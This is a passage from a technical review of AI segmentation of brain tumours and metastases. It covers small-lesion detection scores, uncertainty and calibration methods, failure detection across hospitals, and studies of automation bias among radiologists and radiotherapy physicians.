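The same pattern appears in bone. In *Clinically aligned whole-body MRI segmentation of skeletal metastases via Supervised Anatomical Pretraining* (2026), the best network found 89% of bone metastases of 1 mL or more, with 0.46 false marks per scan. But only a quarter of the lesions annotators had marked were that large.

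### The 2026 BraTS metastasis task

A minimum-size filter leaves the smallest lesions out of the scoring altogether, but the 2026 BraTS metastasis task gives them their own score. It covers lesions under 27 mm³, which is a ball 3.7 mm across. The score is F1, which combines missed and false lesions:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of lesions correctly found, $FP$ the number of false detections and $FN$ the number of lesions missed. The table gives results for enhancing tumour from *Brain Metastases Segmentation for BraTS 2026 Task 1* (Islam and Tabassum, 2026) and *Pre- and Post-Treatment Brain Metastases Segmentation Using nnU-Net with Post-Processing* (Liu and Wang, 2026). The two teams tested on different scans, so only rows from the same team are comparable.

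| Team | Version | Lesion-wise Dice | F1, lesions under 27 mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and Tabassum | Primus | 0.710 | 0.052 |
| Islam and Tabassum | ResEncL | 0.693 | 0.452 |
| Islam and Tabassum | Average of the two | 0.711 | 0.064 |
| Liu and Wang | Before clean-up | 0.616 | 0.360 |
| Liu and Wang | After clean-up | 0.664 | 0.277 |

A hospital that chose by Dice would pick Primus over ResEncL, but Primus finds almost none of the smallest metastases. Islam and Tabassum think this is because Primus, a transformer, divides the scan into blocks about as large as those metastases.

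Averaging the two networks, as is usual practice, did not help much because it can remove a small metastasis that only one of them detects. If ResEncL gives the metastasis a probability of 0.7 and Primus gives it 0.02, the average is 0.36, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the metastasis is left out of the segmentation.

As part of their clean-up, Liu and Wang deleted every enhancing piece smaller than 10 mm³. This raised the lesion-wise Dice by removing false specks, but it also deleted real metastases. *Region-Wise Logit Fusion and Utility-Gated Refinement for Brain Metastasis Segmentation* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off. Stricter clean-up rules raised the average Dice over all regions from 0.666 to 0.709 but lowered the small-lesion F1 from 0.367 to 0.319. Lou, Xu and colleagues then restored small pieces that at least two of their three networks supported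 and that a separate classifier rated as probably real. This brought the small-lesion F1 back to 0.354 without lowering Dice. F1 for lesions of all sizes was 0.779. These scores may be slightly optimistic, because the team chose the final version after comparing 101 sets of results on the same 179 scans.

### A randomised reader study

Luo and colleagues tested whether software helps radiologists outline metastases. Ten radiologists each outlined 203 metastases in 50 patients from five Chinese hospitals, once with the software and once without it, in random order and at least six weeks apart. With the software, the median Dice against two experts' agreed outline rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and the median time per metastasis fell from 140 to 75 seconds.

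The average distance between the reader's surface and the experts' fell by only 0.15 mm, from 0.53 to 0.38 mm, a gain in accuracy that even a 1 mm margin would absorb. The software alone scored 0.91, so the readers added little to its outlines, and starting from its draft may have biased them towards it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown a benefit to patients, such as better local control or less radiation damage.

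The study also provides little evidence about the smallest metastases. The test metastases averaged 12.8 mm in diameter, within the size range where Xu and colleagues' networks found nearly every metastasis. Luo and colleagues also compared the readers' outlines, not how many metastases they found. Han and colleagues' newer blinded comparison of TUM-SAM measured which outlines physicians preferred, so it doesn't provide this evidence either.

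### Which errors a margin hides and which it enlarges

A wide margin protects against missing tissue near the marked tumour, but it also enlarges false islands. The average island remaining in Poel and colleagues' targets had a volume of 1.0 mL after the 3 mm margin, so a spherical island of that size would have measured about 0.14 mL before the margin was added. With an 18 mm margin (15 mm for the CTV and 3 mm for the PTV), the same island would grow to 40 mL, more than the median enhancing tumour before surgery in Johnstad and colleagues' cohort.

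The table compares five errors under an 18 mm margin, as in glioblastoma, and a 1 mm margin, as in radiosurgery. In the first two rows, the tumour is a ball with a radius of 5 mm.

| Error | 18 mm margin | 1 mm margin |
|---|---|---|
| Outline 1 mm too small | All tumour inside the target | All inside, but no allowance left for positioning |
| Outline 3 mm too small | All tumour inside the target | 78% of the tumour outside |
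| Missed 4 mm nodule, 10 mm from the marked tumour | Treated by chance | Untreated |
| Missed lesion, 60 mm away | Untreated | Untreated |
| False speck of 0.14 mL, 60 mm away | Up to 40 mL of healthy brain in the target | About 0.3 mL in the target, at radiosurgery dose |

The glioblastoma margin lets an oncologist accept a Dice of 0.5 for a thin remnant beside the cavity, if someone has checked for islands elsewhere in the brain. In radiosurgery, a 3 mm error that would hardly matter in glioblastoma leaves most of a small metastasis outside the target. If hospitals reduce the glioblastoma margin to 5 mm, the nodule in the third row will no longer happen to get the full dose, and accurate outlines of small remnants will matter more.

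## Whether the software can flag its own errors

A treatment margin doesn't cover a missed metastasis on the other side of the brain, and a clinician can delete a false island only after noticing it. Software that marked its own doubtful regions would help with both problems. Several methods can estimate this doubt, and on scans from before surgery they identify badly outlined tumours fairly well. They are much less dependable for small regions, and most give no warning about a lesion that the network never outlined.

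### How software estimates doubt

The simplest signal comes from the probability that the network already calculates for each voxel. *Entropy* converts that probability, $p$, into a measure of doubt:

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

A voxel's entropy is 0 when $p$, the tumour probability the network gives it, is 0 or 1, and highest, at 0.693, when $p$ is 0.5. Entropy is 0.325 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.056 when $p$ is 0.99. These values use natural logarithms, but some researchers use base 2, which makes the maximum 1. Entropy can miss errors when the network's probabilities are wrong. If the network gives a blood vessel a tumour probability of 0.99, the entropy will be low even though the outline is wrong.

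*Monte Carlo dropout* runs the same scan through the network many times and switches off a different random share of its internal channels each time. Wong and colleagues switched off 20% of the channels and made 20 passes. The software averages the probabilities from the passes and calculates the entropy of the average, which it can then split into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(p_i)+\text{MI}$$

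Here $p_i$ is the probability from pass $i$, $\bar p$ is the average over $N$ passes, and MI, the *mutual information*, measures how much the passes disagree. If every pass gives 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and MI is zero, so the image itself is ambiguous. If half the passes give 0.05 and half give 0.95, the total is still 0.69, but 0.49 of it comes from disagreement. MI is meant to correspond to epistemic uncertainty, and the rest of the total to aleatoric uncertainty.

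An *ensemble* is a set of networks, often five, that developers train separately from different random starting weights. The software can average their probabilities, as with dropout, or compare their finished outlines. The *pairwise Dice* is the average Dice score between every pair of outlines, and a low value means the networks disagree. Ensembles take more computation because every network has to be trained and run.

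*Evidential learning* trains a network to output two numbers for each voxel, the evidence for tumour and the evidence against it. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible probability of tumour is. The estimated probability is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the curve narrows as the evidence grows. With 1 unit of evidence on each side, the estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22. With 49 units on each side, the estimate is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.05.

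Conformal prediction, which Banerji and colleagues recommend, estimates uncertainty from the software's past errors, without using the network's internal workings. For tumour volume, researchers measure how far the software's volume was from an expert's in patients whose scans were not used in training. With 100 such patients, they add and subtract the 91st smallest error to get a range meant to contain the expert's volume for 90% of new patients. If that error is 2 mL, a measured volume of 0.4 mL becomes a range of 0 to 2.4 mL.

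### Ranking errors and stating honest probabilities

A doubt signal such as entropy ranks errors well if it is usually higher for wrong voxels than for correct ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong voxel has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

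Calibration is a separate property. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the voxels at 0.8 really are tumour. To measure this, researchers sort the voxels into bins by predicted probability and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of voxels in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of voxels, $\bar p_b$ is the average predicted probability in the bin, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of its voxels labelled as tumour in the reference.

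Suppose the software gives 500 voxels a tumour probability of 0.9 and another 500 a probability of 0.7, and labels all of them tumour. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second are tumour, the group with the lower probability contains more errors, so the probabilities rank the two groups correctly. But both probabilities are far too high, and the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35.

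A radiologist deciding where to look first needs only good ranking, but a surgeon asking how likely it is that a remnant exceeds 1 mL needs calibrated probabilities.

### Two networks with the same ranking score

Wong and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout on preoperative scans of 126 glioma patients from the 2021 BraTS collection. They used a pretrained network, SegResNet, from a public library and trained a second, UNet-Res, on scans of 1,000 other patients from the same collection.

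| | SegResNet | UNet-Res |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, whole tumour | 0.853 | 0.885 |
| Dice, enhancing tumour | 0.918 | 0.714 |
| AUROC of entropy for errors | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| Average entropy, whole tumour | 0.296 | 0.113 |
| Average entropy, enhancing tumour | 0.336 | 0.054 |
| Calibration error, whole tumour | 0.232 | 0.091 |
| Calibration error, enhancing tumour | 0.170 | 0.915 |

UNet-Res and SegResNet are equally good at signalling their errors, as measured by AUROC. For enhancing tumour, though, UNet-Res had almost no entropy whether its outline was good or bad, even in patients with a Dice score below 0.6. SegResNet's entropy rose as its outlines got worse.

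The AUROC can miss this because it is easy to score well on. Wong and colleagues found that 98.5% of all voxels had a predicted probability below 0.05, and nearly all of those are obvious background. A signal that rated every error as more uncertain than that background, but separated errors from the remaining 1.5% of correct voxels no better than chance, would have an AUROC of 0.985 + 0.015 × 0.5, or about 0.99. That is higher than either network's. Wong and colleagues warn that the many easy voxels can inflate the AUROC.

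Entropy helped sort patients by the quality of the whole-tumour outline. The median Dice was 0.835 in the quarter of patients with the highest SegResNet entropy, compared with 0.925 in the quarter with the lowest. But a hospital couldn't use the same entropy threshold for both networks. In one patient, UNet-Res outlined the whole tumour poorly, with a Dice of 0.552. Its average entropy there was 0.179, about three times its value in a patient whose tumour it outlined well, but well below SegResNet's average across all patients.

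### Where the calibration error of 0.915 comes from

Wong and colleagues attribute UNet-Res's calibration error of 0.915 to a flat calibration curve, in which a voxel had about a 40% chance of being enhancing tumour whether the network gave it a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. A flat curve would make the probabilities useless, but it can't produce an error that large. The gap between the predicted probability and the actual 40% is 0.3 for a prediction of 0.1 and 0.5 for a prediction of 0.9. Even if the network gave every voxel a probability of 1, the calibration error would be only 0.6.

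The choice of voxels must account for the rest of the calibration gap. To keep the background from dominating the result, Wong and colleagues counted only voxels with a predicted probability above 0.1, plus every voxel that the reference labels as tumour. Every voxel counted below 0.1 is therefore tumour, so the observed tumour rate there is always 100% and the gap is at least 0.9, however good the network is. For example, if a network gives 1,000 voxels a probability of 0.05 and 50 of them are tumour, it is perfectly calibrated on those voxels. This calculation would discard the 950 healthy voxels and record a gap of 0.95 for the other 50.

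Missed tumour with a probability below 0.1 would have to make up at least 79% of the counted voxels to bring the calibration error to 0.915, which doesn't fit the Dice score. If the outline consists of the voxels above 0.5, a Dice of 0.714 means that 56% of the voxels in the two outlines together belong to both. These shared voxels are tumour with a probability above 0.5, so each has a gap of at most 0.5, while the others can each have a gap of up to 1. The calibration error therefore can't exceed 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 1 = 0.72.

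The two figures needn't match exactly, because the Dice score is averaged over patients and the calibration error pools all their voxels. But for both to be right, the pooled Dice would have to be below 0.3, and large tumours, which dominate the pool, usually score better than small ones. The most likely explanation seems to be a mistake in how the program handled this network's probabilities. Wong and colleagues repeated the calculation with cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.30 and got calibration errors of 0.888 to 0.948, but they kept all the true tumour voxels each time, so this check couldn't have exposed the problem.

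The low entropy comes from the same probabilities, so the same doubt applies to it. The background calculation above doesn't depend on either figure, and it is enough reason to distrust an AUROC that covers the whole scan.

SegResNet's results may also be too good, because some of the 126 test patients could have been in its training data. Its developers trained it on data from the 2018 BraTS challenge, and the BraTS organisers have carried many patients over from one year's collection to the next. Wong and colleagues rule out leakage because both networks were tested on the same patients, but that reasoning holds only for the network they trained themselves.

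The scores don't show whether SegResNet was trained on some of the test patients. Its Dice for enhancing tumour was 0.918, against 0.79 in its developers' own validation, and an overlap would produce that kind of jump. For the whole tumour, however, it scored 0.853, against 0.903 for the developers. Comparing the patient lists would show whether there was an overlap. Until someone does, SegResNet's Dice and its apparently useful entropy are both weak evidence of how it would perform on new patients.

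### Doubt about a remnant inside a large average

Accurate probabilities can still hide a doubtful remnant if the software reports one average per patient. Take a tumour of 50,000 voxels (50 mL) with an average entropy of 0.100. Now suppose that 175 of those voxels, as many as the cut-off for complete removal, have the maximum entropy of 0.693. The average becomes

$$\frac{49{,}825\times0.100+175\times0.693}{50{,}000}=0.102$$

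No threshold could pick out a rise of 0.002.

Averaging the entropy over the whole brain is even less useful for flagging errors. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, compared several ways of averaging it on preoperative scans from 236 patients. The whole-brain average had almost no correlation with the Dice score, while the average over the predicted tumour had a strong negative correlation, meaning that outlines with higher entropy tended to be worse.

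Another fix is to average the entropy over small blocks and report the block with the highest average. If the 175 voxels above all lie in one block of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels, and the rest of the block has an entropy of 0.100, the block's average is 0.204, twice the normal level. But entropy is also high at the edge of any tumour, so a block along an ordinary border may score just as high. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of averaging on several organs and found only minor gains over a plain average.

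Averaging entropy over the enhancing region alone avoids the dilution but makes small regions look more uncertain than large ones. Suppose the outermost millimetre of every tumour has an entropy of 0.5 and the inside has 0.02. That millimetre holds 14% of the volume of a ball with a radius of 20 mm and 64% of one with a radius of 3.5 mm. The averages are then 0.09 and 0.33, although the entropy at both borders is the same. A threshold that a hospital set on large tumours would flag nearly every small remnant, whether or not its outline was wrong.

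### Lesions that the network never outlines

Uncertainty scores may not flag a nodule that the network has missed. If a network gives every voxel of a faint nodule a tumour probability of 0.01, the entropy is 0.056, close to that of healthy brain. Averaging entropy over the predicted tumour leaves the nodule out, because it lies outside the outline. Dropout and ensembles don't help if every pass or every network misses it. In *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, Le, Tran and Le (2026) count two empty outlines as identical, as BraTS does, so five networks that all miss the only remnant in a scan are scored as agreeing perfectly.

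*IMPACT-Seg* (2026) reports how many structures the software missed, though in normal anatomy on CT and MRI, not tumours. Disagreement between five networks was good at finding badly outlined structures. But one version of the software missed 75 structures entirely and another missed 88, and no uncertainty signal could flag any of these.

Networks can also agree on a false lesion. Zenk and colleagues show a kidney scan in which all five networks in an ensemble outlined the same mass outside the kidney. The ensemble's output showed no sign of uncertainty, so this was a *silent failure*.

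A conformal interval can allow for missed tumour, because its margin comes from past errors, which can include misses. A hospital could collect past patients in whom the software had outlined nothing. If 95% of them had less than 0.3 mL of tumour, a blank result would come with a range of 0 to 0.3 mL. The surgeon would then know that a small remnant is possible, but not where to look for it.

### Volume ranges for meningiomas

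Some of the best evidence that software can put a sensible range around a tumour's volume comes from meningiomas. In *Segmenting with Confidence*, the preprint of their 2026 paper, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues trained ensembles of five evidential networks on 1,655 contrast T1 scans from 788 patients. One ensemble used the same design five times, and another mixed three designs. They tested the ensembles on 68 other scans from 43 patients at the same hospital.

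To get a range for the tumour volume, the software draws many possible probabilities for each voxel from the networks' Beta distributions and keeps the middle 95%. It then measures the tumour volume twice, once with every voxel at the low end of its range and once with every voxel at the high end. The resulting range is wide because all the voxels move to the same extreme at once.

The mixed ensemble had a median Dice of 0.93, and its ranges contained the expert's volume in 93% of scans, close to the 95% target. The single-design ensemble outlined the tumours slightly better, with a median Dice of 0.95, but its ranges contained the expert's volume in only 87% of scans. With Monte Carlo dropout, the ranges contained it in 66% or 72%, depending on the dropout rate. Choosing the software with the best Dice score would therefore have given less reliable ranges.

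The single-design ensemble also scored a median of 0.92 on 353 patients from Duke University, so its outlines remained accurate at another hospital. But Guennoun and colleagues report how often the ranges were right only for their own 68 scans. With so few scans, the true figure for the mixed ensemble could be anywhere from about 84% to 97%.

Meningiomas are also an easier test than glioblastoma remnants. Many are large, evenly bright and sharply bordered, so most of the uncertainty is in a thin layer at the edge, and a volume range calculated by shifting the edge in and out will usually contain the true volume. After glioblastoma surgery, the harder question is whether a bright line is tumour at all. The meningioma study included some postoperative scans, and its uncertainty maps highlighted areas where tumour touched scar tissue or veins, but it illustrates this with only a few cases.

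Guennoun and colleagues also excluded tumours smaller than 0.3 mL, arguing that precise volumes and ranges mean little at that size. This removed 25 of the original 93 scans. They may be right about meningiomas, but the 0.175 mL cut-off for glioblastoma is below their limit. Scores were lower and more variable for tumours between 0.3 and 1 mL, and the software missed a few tumours completely, including some of about 4 mL.

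### Conformal ranges for enhancing tumour

A conformal margin in millilitres is a poor fit for small remnants if it was set using past patients with mostly large tumours. An error of 2 mL is ordinary in a 30 mL tumour, but a margin of 2 mL makes a reading of 0.4 mL almost meaningless. A percentage margin, such as 20%, might be right for the large tumours, but it would be far too narrow for a remnant, giving a 0.4 mL reading a range of 0.32 to 0.48 mL.

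Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran (2026), in *Quantifying Volumetric Risk*, calculated separate ranges for each part of a glioma. They set the margins on 66 patients from the 2020 BraTS collection, with a target of 90%, and tested them on 73 patients from hospitals that had supplied no other data. To allow for the change of hospital, they gave more weight to past patients whose scans resembled those from the new hospitals. They set the margins for overestimates and underestimates separately, then widened them for regions where the software had made large errors on validation scans.

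| Method | Oedema: ranges containing the true volume | Oedema: average width | Enhancing tumour: ranges containing the true volume | Enhancing tumour: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal | 78% | 21.5 mL | 97% | 6.8 mL |
| Weighted for the new hospitals | 86% | 19.2 mL | 100% | 5.9 mL |
| Weighted, separate margins | 85% | 12.5 mL | 89% | 4.8 mL |
| Weighted, separate and widened margins | 90% | 16.8 mL | 90% | 5.1 mL |

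For oedema, the plain method reached 78% against a target of 90%. The full method succeeded in 66 of 73 patients for every region, though with so few patients the true rate could be anywhere from 81 to 96%. The weighting needs a batch of scans from the new hospital, and the mathematical guarantee holds only if the weights are exactly right, which they never are in practice.

For enhancing tumour, the range was about 5 mL wide, even though the software's Dice score was 0.88 and the scans were from before surgery. A range that wide around the surgeon's reading of 0.4 mL would run from zero to several millilitres and include both the 0.175 mL and 1 mL cut-offs. A hospital could probably narrow the range by setting the margin using only past remnants, but it would need expert outlines, and experts often disagree about them.

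Other work also finds that conformal ranges fail when the patients change. *ConfIC-RCA* (2025), which puts ranges around estimated Dice scores, didn't consistently reach its 90% target across datasets, probably because the test scans differed from the calibration scans. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee also fails when the mix of diagnoses changes, even if the images look the same. A tool calibrated on BraTS would have a similar problem if Gothenburg used it on its much smaller remnants. Both *Pitfalls* and *ConRad* (2026), which calculates ranges for measurements of a tumour's size, shape and texture, suggest recalibrating on local patients to fix this.

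### Picking out failed outlines at another hospital

Many studies test whether a single score per patient can pick out the outlines that need correction, which is a more modest goal than measuring the uncertainty about each voxel. In 2024, Zenk and colleagues compared the main methods on scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and Covid lesions. They ranked the outlines by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain ones, and measured the quality of the rest at every possible cut-off.

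Pairwise Dice within an ensemble of five networks was the best method overall. Average entropy from a single network was among the worst and clearly beat a random order only for hearts and prostates. On kidney tumours and Covid lesions, the gap between the two methods was equivalent to more than 0.1 in the average Dice score of the remaining outlines, partly because the ensemble drew better outlines. The prostate and Covid tests used scans from new hospitals. The brain tumour test instead changed the share of low-grade tumours, so it doesn't show how glioma software performs at a new hospital.

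In 2026, Le, Tran and Le tested whether segmentation failures can be detected automatically. They trained networks on BraTS or on a collection from the University of Texas Southwestern, then tested each on both. They counted the fifth of patients with the worst Dice scores as failures. To detect these, they tried entropy, an ensemble of three networks and a *context test*, which replaces the overall brightness and contrast statistics inside the network with those from training scans and measures how much the outline changes. If it changes a lot, the outline probably depends on the scanner as well as the tumour. The table gives the AUROC for picking out the failures.

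| Trained on | Tested on | Entropy, one network | Disagreement, three networks | Context test plus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS | BraTS | 0.871 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| BraTS | Texas | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.895 |
| Texas | BraTS | 0.760 | 0.808 | 0.826 |
| Texas | Texas | 0.905 | 0.852 | 0.920 |

Entropy's performance fell the most on data from elsewhere. The combined method's fell less, but the researchers chose that combination on the same test data. If a clinician reviewed the 20% of patients with the most uncertain segmentations, the combined method would catch 67% of the failures on average, the ensemble 65% and entropy alone 56%. In 100 patients with 20 failures, the best method would miss about 7. The definition of failure averages the Dice scores of the whole tumour, tumour core and enhancing tumour, so a patient with a bad outline of the enhancing tumour and good outlines of the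 other two regions could count as a success.

The results of Mosquera Rojas and colleagues look better. Their 236 test patients came from collections they hadn't used for training, and 17% of the outlines had a Dice score of 0.7 or less. Monte Carlo dropout gave such an outline a higher doubt score than an acceptable one 95% of the time, and ensembles did about as well. This is good evidence that software can flag a badly outlined glioma before surgery, but the figures are for the whole tumour outline, not for small enhancing regions.

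Separating uncertainty into a part attributed to the image and a part attributed to the network, as Banerji and colleagues would like, didn't help to find errors, because each part picked out bad outlines about as well as the total. Guennoun and colleagues call their two parts only "aleatoric-like" and "epistemic-like" because in practice they can rise and fall together.

An error detector can look better on results pooled from several hospitals than it would at any one of them. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, tested a prostate segmentation network whose average Dice score was 0.93 on data from its home hospital, 0.89 at a second hospital and 0.18 at a third. A detector that recognised only which hospital a scan came from would rank the pooled patients quite well, but couldn't pick out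 the bad outlines within a hospital. Two detectors that looked at the image without the outline scored better on the pooled prostate patients than within each hospital. The within-hospital figure is the relevant one for a surgeon, who works at one hospital.

One of the detectors that Joham and colleagues propose compares an outline's shape with those experts have drawn. It did nearly as well within hospitals as the best existing methods. That makes sense for a prostate, which has an expected shape, but a tumour remnant along a cavity wall has none, so the method would probably work much worse there.

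Size doesn't explain all of these results. In *IMPACT-Seg*, disagreement between networks identified bad outlines with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95 even among structures of similar volume, whereas volume alone scored 0.57 to 0.70. Reviewing the most uncertain fifth of the structures caught 75 to 81% of the failures. But both versions of the software still gave overconfident probabilities for individual voxels.

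False alarms add to the work. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of a small structure deep in the brain, the software would flag about 35 of every 100 scans, but only about 15 of those 35 would have a bad outline. Whether the software saves time depends on how long a clinician takes to check and correct a flagged outline, compared with drawing one from scratch.

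## How clinicians review segmentations and read uncertainty

A warning about a doubtful outline helps only if the clinician then finds and fixes the error. The review-based view depends on this, and researchers have tested it by showing clinicians wrong output and recording what they did. Most of these experiments used mammograms or pelvic radiotherapy outlines. None of those below involved glioblastoma remnants, so the effects could be larger or smaller for the surgeon's scan.

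### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 to 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong.

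*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and wrong far more often than a real product should be. Real software also tends to fail on hard cases, where clinicians do badly without help. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians identified the main finding in 27% of the cases where the software was wrong, compared with 24% of those cases when they worked without it. The wrong advice did not measurably reduce their accuracy, because they would have got most of these cases wrong anyway.

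AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a Milan study that used errors that were harder to spot. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and secretly shifted 30% of the software's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the software's rating first, they followed it in 36% of the altered cases. When they made their own rating first, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 34%. Pesapane's team recommends an unaided first reading, but these figures suggest it gives little protection on its own.

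Heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the software, cut both rates to about 17 or 18%. But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps on their third pass through the same mammograms, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

### False marks on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the surgeon's case. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst, on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Commercial software had outlined suspected aneurysms, and half of the scans had at least one false outline, usually around a normal loop or branch of a vessel.

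Three of the readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. They recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of 30 false findings when the false outlines were on screen, compared with 9 of 30 without the outlines. But the software also raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. The three experienced neuroradiologists barely changed their ratings. The table compares the effect of experience in three of these studies.

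| Study | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 20% | 46% |
| Milan study, from AuntMinnieEurope | Followed a wrong rating that they saw first | 42% | 30% |
| Kim and colleagues | Healthy vessel rated "certainly normal", without and with a false mark | 63% and 23% | 63% and 63% |

Experience helps in all three, but only the neuroradiologists in the aneurysm study seem to have been fully protected, and there were only three of them. A neuroradiologist can usually trace an outlined vessel through the neighbouring slices and see that it is normal. A bright line on a cavity wall cannot be checked this way, so the same neuroradiologists might be easier to sway there.

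Two of the nine readers said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark they didn't believe, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. After glioblastoma surgery, a false mark could therefore lead to an extra scan or a discussion of a second operation, even if the radiologist correctly judged it to be false.

### Lesions that the software leaves out

If the software marks nothing, the reader has to search the whole scan as if the software weren't there. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers do this. Ten breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms, then read them again six weeks later with commercial software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 cancer-free mammograms on which it had marked something.

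For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software (about 10 cancers) to 39% with it (between 5 and 6). These were real software errors, which answers part of the objection to the mammogram study's simulated advice. Eye tracking showed that the readers also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images when they had the software, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

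The readers correctly cleared 39% of the falsely marked mammograms with the software, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example with three marks, which the software had scored at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Six of the ten readers had called a false lesion there without the software, but only two did with it, possibly because the scores were low. The researchers advise developers to set thresholds that avoid missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. However, readers spent 34 seconds on images with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on images with none.

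Software can still help overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and separated cancers from normal mammograms better with software than without it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they looked longer at the areas the software had flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software flags the right areas, but it leaves less attention for lesions the software has missed.

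In Gothenburg, the software of Bouget and colleagues found nothing in 23 of every 100 patients who had a remnant. By a rough calculation, if neuroradiologists behaved like the mammography readers, they would find 16 of those 23 remnants when reading alone and 9 after seeing that the software had found nothing. The software would also help them find some remnants in the other 77 patients that they might otherwise have missed, so it could raise or lower the total number they find.

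Readers' attitudes in the aneurysm study suggest that the risk isn't confined to mammography. Many assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might have missed. As far as the study design shows, the test scans contained no such misses, so the study couldn't test whether this trust was harmful.

*Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays* (Moturu, 2026) reports less consistent results. Two radiologists each read 25 scans of children with an inherited cancer risk, with an overlay shading suspicious areas red, then 25 different scans without it. One marked 88 possible lesions with the overlay and 74 without it, and the other marked 22 with it and 59 without it. Both took longer with the overlay.

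The second radiologist may have ignored false alarms or trusted unshaded areas too much. Nobody checked which of the marked lesions were real, and the two sets of scans were different, so the study can't distinguish these explanations. With two readers and no random order, it is weak evidence about overlays in general. It does suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume all its radiologists will use an overlay in the same way.

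### Boundaries that are already drawn

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers correct a badly placed boundary, which is at least visible. They studied 13 physicians who treat bladder cancer in Essen. In this treatment, software redraws the target on a new scan before each session and a physician corrects it. They picked 13 stretches of target surface on which two programs differed by more than 5 mm, and used nearby landmarks such as bone to establish where each stretch should have been. The physicians didn't know which program had drawn the outline they were editing.

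In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that started out worse was still worse after the same physician had edited it. On average, 70% of the original error remained. The most effective physician left 43%, and the least effective left all of it. Most physicians noticed the larger errors, since they made bigger corrections to the worse outline in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but they didn't correct them fully.

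Physicians with more than two years of practice in outlining left about 12 or 13 percentage points less of the error than those with less practice. About 62% of the error remained in the consensus of all 13 physicians' edited outlines. Annotators for BraTS 2024 also started from drafts by neural networks, and if they were drawn towards the drafts in the same way, the reference outlines would contain some of the networks' errors.

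If a spherical remnant has a true volume of 1.2 mL and the software outlines 0.8 mL, the software's boundary is about 0.8 mm too far in. A physician who corrects 30% of that distance gets 0.91 mL, which leaves the patient in the wrong RANO class. The best physician in Essen, who corrected 57%, would reach 1.01 mL and just get the class right. Most of the bladder errors were much larger than 0.8 mm, but the physicians corrected a similar proportion of the distance on the rest of the target surface, where the two programs typically differed by only 1.8 mm.

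Clinicians agree more when they edit the same draft outline, but they are not necessarily more accurate. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, had two oncologists outline the prostate on 15 scans by hand and then by editing a commercial program's outline. The Dice score between the two oncologists rose from 0.78 to 0.89, but their edited outlines were generally no closer to a reference from a separate panel of three experts than their hand-drawn ones were.

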